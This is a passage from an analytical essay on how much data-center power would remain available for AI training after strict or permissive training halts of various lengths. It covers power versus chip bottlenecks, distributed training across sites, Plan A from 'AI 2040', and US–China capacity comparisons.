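The strict two-year halt leaves 31 GW for training, more than two and a half times the 12 GW in use when it began. If companies would otherwise have finished all 50 GW, they would have had 90 GW without a halt. That fits a 2025 forecast by Anthropic that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Training's 30% share of the 90 GW would have been 27 GW, so in this scenario companies would restart with slightly more power for training than if they had never stopped.

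The permissive two-year halt leaves 15 GW ready for training, a little over half of what would have been ready without a halt. The figure stays close to 15 GW for permissive halts of every length because companies build to serve their customers and keep only a small surplus.

Companies could use these amounts of power for training without turning customers away. To train more, a company could take chips back from inference and accept the lost revenue. Halving inference for a few months after the permissive two-year halt would free another 30 GW.

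### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the permissive two-year halt, with 15 GW free for training, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Plausible range | Free for training |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and other permitted work at the end | 40–75 GW | 0–35 GW |
| Projects completed | 25–45 GW | 5–25 GW |
| Energized at the start | 35–45 GW | 10–20 GW |
| Sold to others | 0–5 GW | 10–15 GW |
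| Lost through disuse | 0–2 GW | 13–15 GW |

Growth in inference matters most and is the hardest input to predict. Disuse hardly matters over two years, since owners can mothball plants cheaply and most energized sites would keep their grid connections.

In a strict ten-year halt, the amount of power ready for training would depend most on how much capacity owners had sold. If owners found no buyers for the 25 GW and kept it in working order, training would restart with 32 GW instead of 7 GW.

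### Power, buildings and chips

Training can expand only as fast as its scarcest input allows. A company with 10 GW of power, buildings for 8 GW and chips for 5 GW can train on 5 GW, and more power would not help it.

In 2025 the most common complaint from tech companies was about power. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* In July 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that power was the company's biggest constraint, ahead of chips. A few months later Satya Nadella said Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

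By January 2026, C.C. Wei, who runs the chipmaker TSMC, was telling investors that chips were the bottleneck, not power. His customers had told him this and said they had planned their power years ahead. Europe 2031 also expects chip supply to slow the growth of AI computing to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. But in November Morales still called the power grid the real bottleneck.

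Nadella's account is the most direct evidence, because chips in storage mean that something else was in short supply, but it covers only one company in one year. Power and chips are probably about equally limiting, with power scarcer at particular sites and chips scarcer across the industry.

During a halt, companies could stop ordering training chips within months, but they would go on finishing substations and power plants for years. After the strict two-year halt, they would have 31 GW of available power but, if they had bought no more training chips, only enough chips to use the original 12 GW. If factories could then supply chips for 15 GW a year, and all of them went to training, it would take about 15 months to get enough chips to use the other 19 GW.

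The wait could be longer if chipmakers had canceled their own expansion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that further growth depends on new chip factories as well as new data centers, and a chip factory takes years to build. But new chips would do more work per watt than older ones, so each gigawatt would support more training.

Companies could avoid the wait by stockpiling chips, as the usual overhang argument assumes. At the prices Epoch AI used, chips and servers for 19 GW would cost about $290 billion. A company might hold some of that stock through a six-month halt, but the chips would lose much of their value over two years in storage and would be obsolete after ten.

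### Whether surplus power adds to an overhang

People who worry about an overhang have good reason to count power as well as chips. Power equipment outlasts chips and takes longer to replace, so a company with ready power at the end of a two-year halt would have to wait only for chips.

Contracts also keep projects going, because a buyer that must pay for a plant's output anyway has little to gain from stopping work on the data center that would use it. Off-grid gas plants would have no other customers nearby, so their power would also stay available for AI. Single projects are now large enough to change the totals. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus, which at full size would equal a quarter of the capacity at the start of the example.

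One reply is that investment would largely stop. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* treats financing as a limit on AI's growth, alongside hardware and power, and its fastest scenario requires $2.35 trillion of spending by 2030. Lenders would be unlikely to provide that during a strict halt. Demand forecasts could also fall as quickly as they have risen. BloombergNEF's forecast of US data center demand in 2035 rose from 106 GW to 194 GW in seven months, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026).

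Another reply is that inference would fill the sites. This partly conflicts with the first reply, that investment would collapse, because investors would keep building if inference were growing quickly. Either way, less power would be left for training when the halt ended. But a collapse in investment would leave few sites to return to, while growth in inference would leave many sites, all busy, that companies could move back to training whenever they thought it worth the lost revenue.

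Other customers, such as factories and utilities, would probably take the power in a long halt. A two-year halt is usually too short for that, because a new factory takes about two years to build and an AI company that expected to resume training would not want to sell the power.

Governments could also limit new sites or chips as part of the halt. If the strict two-year halt barred companies from powering up new data centers, training would restart with 6 GW instead of 31 GW. A limit on chips would leave the power in place but delay its use. Limiting sites would slow a restart more, but it would leave half-built substations and power plants unused, and someone would have to pay for them.

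The overhang argument is therefore strongest for a strict halt of about two years. Six months is too short for much extra power to come online, and ten years gives owners time to sell the power or stop building.

### What Plan A would do with data centers

The most detailed proposal for slowing AI, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would let data center construction continue. Under its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China would reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would have to publish their AI research, and dozens of them would catch up with today's leaders.

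Under Plan A, most progress would come from adding computing power, while the deal held back new algorithms. AI companies would still need new power plants and grid connections, which they would use under supervision. Little power would sit idle, so utilities would face smaller losses than in a halt. The danger is that if the deal collapsed, companies would have far more energized capacity than in 2029 and could use it as they liked.

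In AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of computing and let algorithms improve, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting supply would keep the number of completed projects low, so a collapse would release less computing. But it would also cancel many of the power projects that Plan A would use.

### If better algorithms matter more than power

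On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability (Kaplan, 2026). This weakens the case for treating power as the main limit on AI. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations over 100 days would need about 20 MW, or perhaps 40 MW with higher-precision arithmetic. This estimate scales down Epoch AI's calculation that a 10 GW cluster could do about 5 × 10^28 operations in the same time. Even the permissive two-year halt would leave hundreds of times as much power as the run needs.

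Some models need more power to train. Replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models but not necessarily the largest. He guesses that the training run Anthropic postponed until January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That would need roughly 600 MW for 100 days, which a single large campus could supply.

Companies want many gigawatts mainly for other work, such as serving customers, testing ideas and running AI agents that do research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes the pace of software progress proportional to:

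(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labor, the 31 GW left by the strict two-year halt would speed up progress by about 53% compared with the original 12 GW, and the 15 GW left by the permissive halt would speed it up by about 11%. These are rough estimates, because the exponents are uncertain and the formula leaves out the better chips that would arrive. The surplus power would speed up research for as long as it lasted, but it would not produce a far better model on the first day.

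A sudden jump is more likely to come from algorithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025 and was on course to triple again in 2026, so faster growth in power can't explain the acceleration. If researchers kept finding better algorithms during a halt, companies could apply them soon after it ended, using power they already had.

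Companies might not find the best algorithmic improvements without large experiments, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs grow. In his made-up example, a design that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small run improves it fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A halt that allowed only small experiments could leave such gains undiscovered until companies had the chips and power to test them.

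By Kaplan's figures, a power shortage would therefore be a weak safeguard against a jump in AI capabilities after a halt. Limits on research during the halt would matter more. Surplus power could still be harmful, because companies could use it to test and improve whatever researchers had found.

### Training across several sites

The power left over after a halt would be scattered across sites. One campus might have 300 MW to spare because its tenant had cut back, and another might have 500 MW available at a building that never received its chips. Perhaps no single site would have enough for a very large training run.

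Epoch AI worked out how a company could combine such sites, using the example of a 10 GW training run spread over data centers beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW to spare. The largest, in Maryland, produces only about 2% of what it could over a year because it runs mainly at times of peak demand.

Each site keeps its own copy of the model and processes part of every batch of training data. The sites then exchange the model updates they calculated, combine them, and apply the result to every copy before starting the next batch. In the example, a batch takes about five seconds and the exchange takes less than a quarter of a second. Even if every chip waited during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

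The exchange requires 4,800 km of dedicated fiber-optic cable, and the link between each pair of neighboring sites needs 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that this would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Getting permits to lay cable across many states could be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Companies also prefer a single campus because a network adds more points of failure and some future training methods might need faster links.

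After a halt, the buildings and grid connections would already exist, so most of the construction in this example would be unnecessary. If the 15 GW left by the permissive two-year halt were spread evenly over 50 sites, each would have 300 MW, as much as the smallest site in the example. The sites would have chips of different ages, but those with older chips could take a smaller part of each batch. The sites would also have different owners. Reaching an agreement could take longer than laying the cable, because rival owners would have to settle on a price and trust each other with a valuable model.

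Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites, because models at different sites can attempt tasks separately and exchange results less often. Scattered power would therefore be useful for much of modern training even without the full network. One site can handle a run of the size Kaplan describes, so companies would need to combine sites only for much larger runs.

The existing grid could also replace some of the power that owners had sold during a halt. In a 2025 study cited by Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues found that the grid had room for 76 GW of new data centers if they agreed to reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year. These data centers would still need new buildings and substations, so it would take about two years before they could use this power.

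### China and other countries

Power is a weaker limit in China. The country added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 GW in the United States. Roughly two-thirds of the Chinese total was solar, which on average produces much less than its full capacity. But China's coal and gas plants ran at only about half of their capacity.

Projections compiled by Columbia Business School show data centers using 175 more terawatt-hours a year in China by 2030 and 240 more in the United States. China's total electricity use grew by more than 600 terawatt-hours in 2024 alone, while America's grew by less than 100. Normal grid expansion can therefore cover the growth of data centers in China but not in the United States.

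China can also move more power to one place. Some of its long-distance lines carry over 10 GW, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 to 7 GW for the highest-capacity American corridors.

Chips limit China more than power does, because of US export controls and its chipmakers' lack of the most advanced machines. China has about 11% of the world's AI computing capacity, and *Compute Forecast* expects 15% by 2031. Europe's share is about 5% and would be slightly lower by then. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

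If the United States halted training alone, its energized sites would give it some insurance against falling behind China. At an 11% share, China would have about 4.4 GW of the 40 GW in the example. Even if that doubled every year, it would be less than 18 GW after two years, while American companies would still have at least the roughly 30 GW they started with. A US government worried about falling behind would have a reason to pay to keep those sites ready.

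Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal. That effect would fade if Chinese researchers made the important discoveries themselves, and judging by Kaplan's figures, they could do so with far less than 18 GW. American companies might also move training abroad unless the halt covered their foreign operations. Europe has little spare capacity for them, but the Gulf states are building quickly.

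If several countries agreed to a halt, ready power would make the agreement less stable. A country with idle chips at sites that already had power could resume training within days of leaving the agreement. If it first had to buy chips or build substations, the others would have months or years to respond. Each government might therefore want to keep its own ready capacity while its rivals gave up theirs.

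An agreement to hand power to other users would affect the United States more than China, because China could replace the lost power faster. The United States would therefore probably insist on limits on chips as well. China, which has fewer chips and more power, would prefer limits on sites.

Neither kind of limit would easily prevent a small secret project. A run that needs 20 to 40 MW would fit inside an ordinary data center. Inspectors could use power data to detect preparations for a multi-gigawatt restart, but they would need access to the chips or the researchers to find a run as small as those that produced most of Anthropic's 2026 models.
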